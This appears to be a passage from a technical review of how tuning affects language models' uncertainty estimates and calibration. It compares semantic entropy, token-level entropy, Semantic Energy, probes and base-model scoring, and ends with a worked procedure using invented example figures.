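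### Reasoning models and current systems

None of these comparisons covers the latest commercial models or a model trained with RLVR to reason at length. The newest commercial model among the semantic entropy results is GPT-5.4, and the standard measure did poorly on it in Pawar and colleagues' tests. Farquhar and colleagues' figure of 0.790 is for models from 2023 and may not hold for current ones.

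Results from ordinary chat models may not carry over to reasoning models. Wu and colleagues found that RLVR can move token entropy and answer entropy in opposite directions, but they didn't measure how well either predicted errors. Researchers comparing the two measures would also have to specify which tokens they average entropy over. The reasoning may contain thousands of filler tokens. The final reply mostly repeats the conclusion already reached in the reasoning, so the reply's token entropy could be close to zero whether the answer is right or wrong.

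### A fair test of the effect of tuning

Comparing the two measures on a tuned model can show which detects errors better there, but not whether tuning changed their ranking. To learn that, researchers need to test both measures on the base and tuned checkpoints of one model, with the same questions, sampling settings, judge and clustering method. Suppose semantic entropy's AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.70 after tuning and token-level entropy's falls from 0.72 to 0.70. Testing only the tuned model would show the tie, but not that semantic entropy's AUROC fell by 0.08 more than token-level entropy's.

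Raveendran and colleagues come closest to this design, because they tested both Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat on all five datasets. They tried both ordinary semantic entropy and a new version that clusters answers by their embeddings. On the chat model, the new version had the highest or joint-highest AUROC of the seven scores on every dataset except SVAMP. Clustering by meaning can therefore still perform as well as predictive entropy after SFT and RLHF, but a high rank doesn't show that the score works as well as it did before tuning.

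The study still isn't a fair test. Predictive entropy depends on sampled answers, so it can't substitute for the token-level entropy of one answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat had both SFT and RLHF, so no change from its base model could be attributed to preference tuning alone.

The new version's clustering also differs between the two models, because Raveendran and colleagues chose its settings separately for each model and dataset, picking those with the highest AUROC on labelled questions. The limit on a cluster's spread averaged 0.13 for the base model and 0.23 for the chat model, so the same ten answers could get different entropies depending on which model wrote them. The method also splits the answers into at least two clusters unless their embeddings are practically identical, so part of its score on a repetitive model may come from differences in wording.

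Cheng and colleagues have already measured token entropy and semantic diversity on base and tuned versions of three models, including on mathematics. They could provide most of the missing evidence by marking the answers as right or wrong and calculating an AUROC for each measure. Tülu 3 and OLMo have public checkpoints from each training stage, so researchers could also use them to separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning.

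The test would have to be large. If each of the four AUROCs has a standard deviation of 0.025 and their errors are independent, the difference between the two changes has a standard deviation of 0.05 and a 95% margin of error of about 0.10. Reducing that margin to 0.03 would take roughly eleven times as many questions. Using the same questions throughout should help, because the four errors would then partly cancel.

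## Are a tuned model's probabilities still calibrated?

A tuned model's probabilities are often not calibrated. When base models answer directly, their confidence usually matches how often they are right. Tuning tends to make models overconfident, and DPO and reinforcement learning seem to do this more than SFT. AUROC can't reveal overconfidence, but a user who accepts only answers with at least a 90% chance of being right needs accurate probabilities.

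### The early evidence

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) mainly studied base models. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in the right format. The answer to such a question is a single token, so that token's probability is the model's confidence in the answer.

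In a quick extra experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested a model after RLHF. It at first looked very miscalibrated, which they attributed to reinforcement learning concentrating a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem, and the same temperature worked for several separate evaluations, as we would expect if tuning had roughly raised the model's probabilities to a power. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86 and one of 0.999 into 0.94. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature couldn't correct.

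OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report plotted the model's calibration before and after tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues cite it as evidence that base models' next-token probabilities are typically calibrated and that RLHF often harms calibration on multiple-choice questions. These results don't cover open questions, where a model can word the same answer in several ways and no single token's probability measures the model's confidence in that answer.

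### Confidence in a meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues define semantic confidence as the share of samples in the largest semantic cluster. If 35 of 50 samples answer Paris, the semantic confidence is 0.7. A model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if the largest cluster's answer is correct for 70% of the questions with a semantic confidence of 0.7, and the same holds at every other confidence level.

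Semantic entropy uses the same clusters as semantic confidence but also depends on how the samples outside the largest cluster divide. Semantic confidence is 0.6 both for clusters of 60% and 40% and for a cluster of 60% with four of 10%, but the entropy is 0.67 nats in the first case and 1.23 in the second. When every sample agrees, semantic confidence is 1, so a calibrated model would rarely be wrong. Liu's tuned Qwen3-14B was wrong on about 43% of such questions, so it was far from calibrated even if many of the grades were mistaken.

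The number of samples also affects how calibrated a model looks. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the larger cluster will contain 62% of ten samples on average, because the samples usually don't divide exactly in half. With 50 samples, the figure is 56%. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore look 12 percentage points overconfident on these questions with only ten samples.

### Why predicting text should calibrate meanings

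Pre-training never asks a model how sure it is of a meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibration emerges anyway because a miscalibrated model could easily reduce its prediction loss. Suppose that on some group of questions a base model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7, adding up all the wordings, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The part of the loss that depends on the choice between this answer and all others is

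$$-(0.6\ln 0.7 + 0.4\ln 0.3) = 0.696 \text{ nats}$$

Lowering the favourite's probability to 0.6, and raising the others in proportion, would reduce the loss to 0.673. They prove that a model's semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. The proof doesn't show that training makes such adjustments. For that, they assume that pre-training makes the improvements that are easy for the model to learn, which has partial theoretical support.

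An adjustment to the probabilities of a model's answers is easy to learn only if the model can predict its answer before writing it. Suppose a model starts its reply with "Paris" with probability 0.4, "The" with 0.5 and "Rome" with 0.1. Starting with "Paris" always leads to the answer Paris, "The" leads to it 60% of the time and "Rome" never does, so the overall probability of Paris is 0.7. To lower that to 0.6, the model must change the three first-token probabilities to about 0.34, 0.52 and 0.13, and the chance of Paris after "The" to about 0.49. It can do this only if it can already estimate, at the first token, how likely each opening is to lead to Paris, though it doesn't need to estimate whether Paris is correct.

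A model can plausibly predict its answer to a question about a capital city before it starts writing. For a ten-step mathematics problem, it usually can't predict the answer until it has done the working. The argument that minimising prediction loss makes a model calibrated therefore applies to base models that answer directly, but not to those that reason first. It doesn't apply to RLHF, DPO or RLVR either, because none of them minimises prediction loss. SFT does, so an SFT model should stay calibrated on questions like those in its training data.

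Nakkiran and colleagues tested the part about advance prediction on five Qwen2.5 base models, using GSM8K and three answer styles. For each model, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's final answers directly from the question. Calibration error was low for the models and styles where the add-on predicted well. The worst cases were those with written reasoning and the smallest model answering in full sentences.

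### What the measurements show

The main experiment covered base and tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or (for mathematics only) after written reasoning. The researchers took 50 samples per question at temperature 1 and measured a smoothed expected calibration error, producing more than 650 results.

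Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. Accuracy had no visible relationship with calibration error. Many tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

On OpenMathInstruct, the base versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors between 0.017 and 0.031 when they answered directly. The tuned versions' largest errors were about 0.95, which is possible only if a model is almost always certain and almost always wrong. These errors probably occurred when the prompt demanded an answer without any working. Qwen models sometimes started reasoning even when told to reply with one word, so the errors may be partly due to format.

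The clearest comparison of training methods uses Mistral-7B and the two Zephyr models made from it. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the base and SFT models were better calibrated. Liu tested the same series of models on different questions and found that only 4% of questions had a single cluster after DPO. The two findings are compatible because a model can be badly overconfident without giving the same answer in every sample. For example, suppose tuning raises an answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.8, but the answer is still right only 60% of the time. Ten samples will then all give that answer only about 11% of the time.

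When models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems, base models became underconfident, while tuned models were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct. Suppose 60% of a model's solutions to every problem reach the right answer and the rest are spread across different wrong answers. The most common answer is then always right, but its semantic confidence is only 0.6. That is too low for a user who takes the most common answer, but correct for a user who takes a single sample.

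Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect their argument to hold on TruthfulQA, even for base models, because its questions aren't typical of the training data. Liu's results on that dataset are therefore weak evidence that preference tuning caused the miscalibration.

### SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO on the same data

To isolate the effect of the training objective, Xie, Liu and Yao (*Know When You're Wrong*, 2026) trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, GRPO and DPO on the same 35,000 examples, for 1,600 steps each. They tested the copies on seven tasks, including GSM8K and TriviaQA.

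Their confidence score is neither of the two entropies. For classification, it is the probability of the chosen label divided by the total for all valid labels. For open questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and calculated

$$\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

This is a variant of P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced. The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

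| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After further SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After further GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After further DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT gave much better calibration than GRPO or DPO. Xie, Liu and Yao also write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but on average only DPO's AUROC got worse. Calibration error fell after both. They attribute this to better accuracy, since a model that is always certain has a smaller error if it is right more often. That can't explain TriviaQA, where accuracy fell from 54.2% to 53.3% after DPO while the error fell from 0.255 to 0.172. They note that on this dataset the point at which confidence jumps from near zero to near one had moved closer to an accuracy of 50%.

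The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that SFT can restore calibration but doesn't measure how much the earlier training had damaged it. The SFT data also included right and wrong answers with the correct verdict on each, which ordinary SFT on chat replies may not contain. For GSM8K and TriviaQA, the rejected answer in each DPO pair was an empty string. Human raters usually compare two real answers, so these pairs are a poor imitation of ordinary preference tuning.

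For the open tasks, the SFT examples were the model's own correct answers. With these examples, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 92.5% to 94.6%, but it fell to 83.1% when the researchers used the dataset's original solutions instead.

The starting model was miscalibrated on TriviaQA. When Xie, Liu and Yao sorted its answers by confidence into ten equal groups, the top six all had an average confidence of 1.000, but their accuracy ranged from 45% to 94%. After SFT, the top six groups had average confidence between 0.46 and 0.94 and accuracy between 44% and 98%. Even before SFT, accuracy rose from each group to the next, so the confidence scores must have differed beyond the third decimal place.

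A confidence threshold is hard to use when scores are this compressed. In one test, a system fetched documents whenever the model's confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with retrieval only from 25% to 31% for the starting model, but from 2% to 84% for the SFT model. At similar retrieval rates, the SFT model had a small advantage, gaining 8.3 percentage points of accuracy by retrieving for 19% of questions, compared with 7.9 points at 22% for the starting model.

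Calibration also varies a lot between tuned models. Xie, Liu and Yao tested five of them without further training. Gemma-3-4B had an average error of 0.256, while GLM-4-9B had an average error of 0.111 and stayed below 0.04 on three of the four classification tasks.

### When supervised tuning harms calibration

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always preserve calibration. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) asked models to sort sentences from medical abstracts into four types of causal claim. The models included Pythia, a family of base models, and Dolly, a version of Pythia fine-tuned on instructions.

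| Size | Accuracy, Pythia | Accuracy, Dolly | Calibration error, Pythia | Calibration error, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 25.1% | 24.0% | 0.131 | 0.363 |
| 12 billion | 23.1% | 21.2% | 0.149 | 0.564 |

All four models were right about 25% of the time, as random guessing would be. Pythia's probabilities were almost equal across the four options, so its low confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Dolly was just as inaccurate but much more confident. This fits the loss argument if training on general instructions did nothing to match Dolly's confidence to its accuracy on medical sentences. The result also shows that calibrated confidence can be of little use, because Pythia's was nearly constant and could hardly separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

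### Human uncertainty and internal activations

Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, compared the base and tuned versions of 15 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They asked whether models are uncertain about the same questions as people. They measured human uncertainty by the entropy of the answers people chose and, on one set of general-knowledge questions, also by how long people took to respond. They measured the models' uncertainty from one pass through the network, using measures such as token-level entropy and the probability of the top token.

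Human and model uncertainty had a weak to moderate positive correlation on the multiple-choice version of the general-knowledge questions, and the correlation was lower for tuned models on nearly every measure. It was very weak on opinion questions and almost absent when the models had to write their own answers. A model whose uncertainty matches people's isn't necessarily good at detecting its own errors, because it may be able to answer questions that people can't.

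On the multiple-choice questions, many measures were also less well calibrated after tuning. The probability of the chosen option was well calibrated for most models but badly miscalibrated for the tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. On written answers, however, tuning improved the calibration of some measures.

The calibration errors for entropy need careful interpretation because Moore and colleagues convert entropy to confidence by dividing it by its maximum and subtracting the result from one. If a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens assigns A and B a probability of 0.5 each, its entropy is 0.69 nats out of a possible 11.8, and the formula gives a confidence of 0.94.

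They also report that models tend to be better calibrated than people, whose errors were between 0.21 and 0.45. But they calculated human error separately for each question and model error over groups of questions, so the two aren't comparable. For example, if people are 70% confident on two questions and right 50% of the time on one and 90% on the other, their error is 0.2 on each question but zero when the two are grouped.

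Moore and colleagues trained a linear regression on each layer's activations to predict human uncertainty, to test whether the activations contain more information about it than the models' output probabilities do. For Gemma 2 9B, the best correlation was about 0.6, compared with 0.32 from the output probabilities. Part of this gap must come from fitting the regression to human data, which wasn't done for the output measures, and the two figures are different kinds of correlation. Still, the result suggests that a model can represent how hard a question is without this appearing in its next-token probabilities.

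### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration converts a model's scores into better probabilities using questions with known answers. Temperature scaling chooses the single temperature at which the model's probabilities best fit those answers. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to any score $s$, including an entropy:

$$P(\text{right}\mid s)=\sigma(as+b)$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ come from the labelled questions. For a confidence score, $a$ should be positive, so a higher score always gives a higher probability, which leaves the AUROC unchanged. Rescaling could spread out the compressed TriviaQA scores and make cut-offs usable, but it couldn't reproduce the rise in AUROC that came with SFT.

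A temperature that corrects a model's confidence on one task may not work on another. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, the least confident tenth of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's answers before further training had an average confidence of 0.94 but an accuracy of 55%. On GSM8K, the figures were 0.93 and 76%. Going by these averages, matching confidence to accuracy would take a temperature of about 13 on BoolQ and 2.3 on GSM8K, so a single temperature, such as the 2.5 that Kadavath and colleagues used, can't correct both.

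To improve a tuned model's calibration, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, train a predictor that uses the model's internal features to set a temperature for each token. They report that this improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks, without losing the performance gains from RLHF.

Raising the temperature doesn't correct overconfident wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models were still more likely to express certainty than doubt at the highest temperature. Reward models may be part of the reason. One openly available reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added certainty 0.82 and hedged statements −1.86, so a model trained on it would learn not to hedge. Asking for confidence as a percentage can work better. With a suitable prompt,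 some models tuned with RLHF state percentages that are better calibrated than their token probabilities.

No rescaling can separate answers with the same score. For the questions on which all of Qwen3-14B's samples agreed, recalibration could lower the semantic confidence from 1 to 0.57. That would be correct on average, but any cut-off would still accept or reject all these answers together. Rounding can create the same problem. If Xie, Liu and Yao had kept only three decimal places, most of the answers in the top six TriviaQA groups would have tied at 1.000, and no later correction could have recovered their order.

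## What can be done when every sample agrees?

When all the samples for a question share one meaning, semantic entropy is zero and can't separate the question from others that score zero. Recalibration can't separate them either. A better estimate of the entropy can help if the model still gives other meanings some probability. If the model gives nearly all the probability to one wrong meaning, any warning has to come from another source, such as token probabilities, hidden states or the base model. Tuning methods that preserve variety might prevent some of these ties, but most users can't retrain the model they use.

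### What agreement shows

If a meaning has a probability of 5%, ten samples will miss it about 60% of the time. Ten matching answers show only, with 95% confidence, that the other meanings have a total probability of at most 26%, because at 26% all ten samples would still give the main meaning about 5% of the time. A hundred matching answers lower that limit to 3%, but generating them takes ten times as much compute.

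### Estimating the meanings that didn't appear

The ecologists' correction for unseen meanings has no effect when every sample agrees, which is when a correction to semantic entropy would be most useful. It adds meanings only if some meaning occurs exactly once among the samples, so if ten samples share one meaning, the estimated number of meanings is still one.

McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate that uses degrees of entailment. An entailment classifier gives every pair of answers a probability that each follows from the other, and the estimate is calculated from the eigenvalues of the resulting network. If ten answers all entail one another with the same probability $w$, and each entails itself with certainty, the estimated number of meanings is

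$$1 + \frac{9(1-w)}{1+9w}$$

This is 1 if the answers are fully equivalent and 10 if they have nothing in common. At $w = 0.99$ it is 1.01, and at $w = 0.80$ it is 1.22. The answers to each question might form a single cluster, but the corrected entropies would be about 0.01 and 0.16 nats, which breaks the tie.

McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven uncertainty scores by how well they detected errors in five instruction-tuned models. The entailment estimate ranked between first and third, allowing for statistical uncertainty, and the combined estimate between first and fourth. Standard semantic entropy and the ecological correction on its own both ranked between seventh and eleventh. The improvement therefore seems to come from the degrees of entailment rather than the allowance for unseen meanings. Predictive entropy, which treats every wording as a separate answer, ranked third or fourth,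 so differences in wording may contain useful information about errors.

The correction can also overestimate the entropy. On three questions, Gemma-3-12B happened to give a very rare second meaning within the first ten samples, and the corrected entropy was about ten times too high.

Ciosek and colleagues take a Bayesian approach. They start with a belief about how the model might divide its probability between $K$ meanings, then update it with the samples. If meaning $j$ appears $c_j$ times in $N$ samples, the expected semantic entropy is

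$$\mathbb{E}[h] = \psi(K\alpha+N+1)-\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha+c_j}{K\alpha+N}\,\psi(\alpha+c_j+1)$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the initial belief. With two possible meanings, $\alpha = 1$ and ten matching samples, the estimate is 0.25 nats rather than zero.

This formula would still give the same score to every question with ten matching samples, so the method also uses the probabilities of the sampled answers. A meaning must be at least as probable as all its distinct sampled wordings combined. If the wordings sampled for one question have a total probability of 0.98, the other meaning can have at most 0.02, and the estimate falls to about 0.05 nats. If the total for another question is only 0.30, the estimate stays at about 0.25 nats.

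The limit is weak for long answers, because a 40-token answer with a probability of 0.95 at every token has a total probability of only 0.13. The estimate can also be higher just because the model has many ways to word the same answer. The number of possible meanings, $K$, is unknown in practice, so Ciosek and colleagues average over values of $K$, weighting each by how often it occurred on 200 training questions. If a tuned model gave only one meaning on most of those questions, this average would also be close to zero when the samples agree.

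The Bayesian estimate had a higher AUROC than count-based semantic entropy in all 12 comparisons, across three tuned models and four datasets. The average gain was 0.07 with two samples per question and 0.016 with five, so the method is mainly a way to use fewer samples. These averages cover all questions, so they don't show how well the method separates right from wrong answers when every sample agrees.

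### Drawing out other meanings

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to get more varied answers, but it may not make semantic entropy more useful. In Liu's test, temperatures above 1 barely reduced Qwen3-14B's single-cluster rate. A high temperature also adds nonsense, which makes the model look uncertain about questions it can answer.

Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, instead steer each new answer away from the meanings already sampled. They change the model's token probabilities to

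$$\log q(y_t\mid y_{<t}) = \log p(y_t\mid y_{<t}) - \lambda\max_{s\in\mathcal{S}}E(y_{\le t},s)$$

up to rescaling, where $p$ is the model's own distribution and $\mathcal{S}$ contains the earlier answers. $E$ is the average probability of entailment in the two directions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Entailment classifiers normally expect complete sentences, so Park and Cho fine-tuned about 0.3% of one classifier's parameters to handle unfinished ones.

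The steered samples exaggerate the model's uncertainty, so each needs a weight equal to its original probability divided by its steered probability. Suppose the model gives answer A a probability of 0.95 and answer B 0.05, and steering makes them equally likely. If five of ten samples are A and five are B, each A has a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 and each B a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The totals are 9.5 and 0.5, which restores the original 95/5 split and gives a semantic entropy of 0.20 nats. Ten ordinary samples would miss B 60% of the time, compared with 0.1% for ten steered samples.

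The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama 3 8B-Instruct, with 16 samples per question. AmbigQA consists of ambiguous questions.

| Dataset | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| AmbigQA | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Steering helped on three datasets, while the higher temperature made semantic entropy much worse on two. Ordinary sampling already scored 0.88 on TruthfulQA. Liu found 0.548 with Qwen3-14B, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the models and sample sizes differ, and Park and Cho marked answers by word overlap with a reference.

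Park and Cho also describe a correction meant to make the estimate less noisy. As printed, the formula for it always equals zero because it sums weighted deviations from the weighted mean, so implementing it as written would bring no benefit.

Steering takes a lot of time and computation. Each answer depends on the previous ones, so the samples can't all be generated at once. If the program considers 20 candidate tokens at each step of a 20-token answer, ten answers would require about 36,000 entailment judgements, compared with at most 90 to cluster them afterwards.

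Steering also can't make a nearly certain model uncertain. If the second meaning has a probability of one in a million, steered sampling may produce it, but the weights will reduce the semantic entropy to about 0.000015 nats. These values can still rank questions correctly if tuning has sharpened every answer in the same way, but not if it has made the model more certain of a misconception than of its correct answers.

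Verbalized Sampling changes only the prompt, which asks for several answers in one reply, each with a probability. A program can then cluster the answers, add up the stated probabilities in each cluster and calculate the entropy. This might work because, in Jang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o could write out a distribution accurately even though its separate samples were nearly all the same.

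That experiment gave the model the correct distribution, whereas a factual question requires the model to estimate its own uncertainty. A model asked for five answers may invent four alternatives to the one it knows, so the number of meanings in the reply is a poor uncertainty score. The probabilities the model states may be a better score, but Zhang and colleagues designed the method to increase variety, so its AUROC would have to be measured separately.

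### Differences within one cluster

Answers in the same cluster can still differ in ways that help detect errors. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, leave out clustering and compare every answer with every other:

$$S_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{f(a_i,a_j)/\tau},\qquad \mathrm{SNNE} = -\frac{\ln S_1 + \dots + \ln S_n}{n}$$

The function $f$ measures how similar two answers are, and $\tau$ is a scale factor, usually 1. $S_i$ is large when answer $a_i$ resembles the others. The preferred similarity measure is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Ten identical answers score −3.30. If each pair has a similarity of 0.5, the score rises to −2.87, even if a clustering program would put all ten answers together.

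On five question-answering datasets, average AUROC for six models ranged from 0.80 to 0.84, compared with 0.78 to 0.82 for count-based semantic entropy. Each model's gain was between 0.01 and 0.04. For Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD, the gain was especially large on questions whose samples formed many clusters, so the averages may overstate the benefit when all the samples agree.

The marking may also favour this method. Nguyen and colleagues used word overlap both to compare the samples and to decide whether an answer was right. A wordy correct answer could look uncertain and be marked wrong for the same reason.

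Pawar and colleagues' results with von Neumann entropy are more direct evidence that similarity scores can help with tied questions. The score worked well for GPT-5.4 on financial summaries, where the samples for nearly every wrong answer formed a single cluster. But it did worse than chance with GPT-4.1-mini, so it is worth testing on each model before use.

### Semantic Energy

Semantic Energy, the method of Ma and colleagues, uses the raw logits that the softmax turns into probabilities. It starts like semantic entropy, by sampling several answers and clustering them by meaning. For each answer, it then averages the logits of the tokens the model chose and reverses the sign. Finally, it adds up these values within a cluster and divides by the total number of samples:

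$$E(c) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y\in c}\frac{1}{T_y}\sum_{t=1}^{T_y}z(y_t)$$

$T_y$ is the number of tokens in answer $y$, and $z(y_t)$ is the logit of its token at position $t$. Lower energy means greater confidence. If five samples all share one meaning and have an average logit of 20, the energy is −20. If only three of the five shared that meaning, it would be −12. The score therefore still depends on agreement, but it can also differ between questions on which every sample agrees.

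Converting logits to probabilities discards their overall size. Logits of 20, 18 and 15 give the same three probabilities as logits of 10, 8 and 5, about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. Token-level entropy is therefore the same in both cases, but the energy of the top token is −20 in the first and −10 in the second. Ma and colleagues argue that larger logits indicate that the model has had enough training on similar material.

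They tested Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B on TriviaQA and Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in Chinese. The table covers only questions whose samples formed one cluster, where semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.50 by definition.

| Model and dataset | Wrong answers | AUROC of Semantic Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese SimpleQA | 44% | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 25% | 0.621 |
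| ERNIE-21B-A3B, Chinese SimpleQA | 23% | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 14% | 0.658 |

These scores are useful but too low for a strict filter. With a cut-off that accepts 95% of the right answers in this group, Semantic Energy still accepts 80% to 88% of the wrong ones. Over all questions, including those with several clusters, it raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06. It also did better than semantic entropy with Qwen's reasoning mode on, when Ma and colleagues scored only the reply after the reasoning.

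The main comparison doesn't show that raw logits are better than token probabilities. Liu's token-level entropy had an AUROC of 0.603 on single-cluster questions, which is within the range of Semantic Energy's results, though on a different model and dataset. Researchers would need to calculate both scores from the same answers to find out whether logits add anything.

The theory behind the method is also incomplete. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities or the training loss, so ordinary training gives their overall level no fixed meaning. If a model's logits were negative, the formula would make larger clusters look less certain. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits aren't strictly energies, and suggest that they behave like energies only because of how developers initialise and regularise the model.

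### Reading uncertainty from hidden states

Kossen and colleagues train probes that predict semantic entropy without drawing extra samples from the deployed model. For each training question, they record the model's hidden state, a list of numbers from one of its layers. They also sample ten answers at temperature 1 and calculate the answers' semantic entropy. Each probe is a logistic regression that learns to predict from the hidden state whether this entropy is high or low.

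Training a probe requires questions but not their correct answers. The probe can use the hidden state near the end of an answer, or the one at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. Kossen and colleagues found that these probes detected errors better on new tasks than probes trained directly on whether answers were right. They still did worse than methods that drew about ten samples.

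A probe trained on a model that repeats itself may learn to reproduce the model's zero entropies, because every question whose samples agree is labelled "low", whether the answer is right or wrong. The cut-off between low and high can make this worse, because it is chosen to make the entropies within each group as similar as possible. Suppose 60 training questions have an entropy of zero, 20 have one dissenting sample in ten (0.325 nats) and 20 have an entropy of 1.5 nats. The best cut-off puts the first 80 questions in the low group, so the probe learns to treat one dissenting sample the same as full agreement.

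The probe might still do better than its labels. It returns a probability rather than just "high" or "low", and a question with a rare second meaning may have a hidden state similar to those of questions where the samples disagree. If so, the probe would give that question a higher score even when its ten samples all matched. Researchers could test this by measuring the probe's AUROC on single-cluster questions alone.

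If the AUROC is near 0.5 when every sample agrees, a trained probe is the obvious alternative. It can learn to recognise consistent errors, but it needs answers labelled right or wrong and may not work as well on a new task.

### Scoring the answer with the base model

If tuning has hidden a model's uncertainty, the probabilities from the base model (the model before tuning) may still show it. A user could generate an answer with the tuned model, then calculate its probability under the base model. In the earlier example of a misconception, the wrong answer had a probability of 0.40 before tuning and 0.99 afterwards, compared with 0.90 for the right answer to another question. Only the base model's probabilities ranked the right answer above the wrong one.

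Khoriaty and colleagues used a separate base model to measure how varied a tuned model's answers are, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are usually well calibrated when they answer directly. These results make it plausible that base-model scores could help detect a tuned model's errors, but neither study tested how well they do this.

Differences in style could distort the score a base model gives a tuned model's answer. The base model may assign "Canberra" a high probability but give the tuned model's polite full sentence a very low one. Users could avoid this by extracting the short answer before scoring it, or by sampling ten short answers from the base model and counting how many match the tuned model's answer. If only four match, the answer is worth checking even when the tuned model repeats it every time.

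The base model could also wrongly flag correct answers to problems that the tuned model learned to solve during tuning. This is most likely in mathematics, where the tuned model may reach the right answer through reasoning that the base model rarely produces. If the base model has learned the same misconception as the tuned model, its score will support the wrong answer. A fair test would compare base-model scores with the tuned model's token-level entropy on the same single-cluster questions.

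### What access each method needs

| Method | Access needed | Extra answers from the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Count-based semantic entropy, alphabet size, SNNE | Text | About ten |
| Verbalized Sampling | Text | One longer reply |
| Token-level entropy | Log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens | None |
| Bayesian semantic entropy | Log-probabilities of the sampled tokens | One or more |
| Diversity-steered sampling | Control over each next-token choice | About ten, one after another |
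| Semantic Energy | Raw logits | Several |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | None after training |
| Base-model scoring | The base model and its log-probabilities | None |

Log-probabilities can't replace raw logits in Semantic Energy, because the softmax removes the overall level of the logits. Users who run an open-weight model themselves can get everything in the table if its developer has also released the base version.

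Commercial interfaces give much less access. In 2025, *Certain but not Probable?* reported that OpenAI and DeepSeek provided top-20 log-probabilities. These are enough to approximate token-level entropy and calculate the Bayesian estimate, but not to use Semantic Energy or a probe. Providers can change this access or limit it to some of their models, so it makes sense to send a test request to the exact model first.

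### A working procedure

A user can choose between these methods by testing them on labelled questions from the task the model will perform. The following example uses 100 invented questions and assumes that the user can accept an error rate of 10%.

For each question, the user first collects one low-temperature answer, marks it right or wrong, and draws ten samples at temperature 1. The user then quickly checks the clusters by eye, because clustering programs make mistakes. In a comparison by McCabe and colleagues, a small entailment classifier and a human annotator agreed on 85% to 89% of answer pairs. Suppose the results are as follows.

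| Invented questions | Number | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 100 | 32 | 32% |
| Samples disagree | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Samples agree | 60 | 12 | 20% |

The single-cluster rate is 60%. Agreement is useful here because the error rate is much lower when the samples agree, but that error rate is still 20%, twice what the user can accept. No cut-off on semantic entropy can lower it further, because all 60 questions on which the samples agree have a score of zero.

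If only 2% of the answers in this group had been wrong, the user could accept them all. If the error rate had been about the same with and without agreement, as in Liu's TruthfulQA results, drawing ten samples would add little, and a score that takes less compute might work as well.

The next step is to compare other scores on the 60 tied questions. Token-level entropy is a good starting point because it needs no more samples. Answer length needs none either, and it predicted errors better than entropy did in Liu's GSM8K test. Suppose the user splits the 60 questions in half by token-level entropy.

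| Invented questions where samples agree | Number | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower token-level entropy | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Higher token-level entropy | 30 | 9 | 30% |

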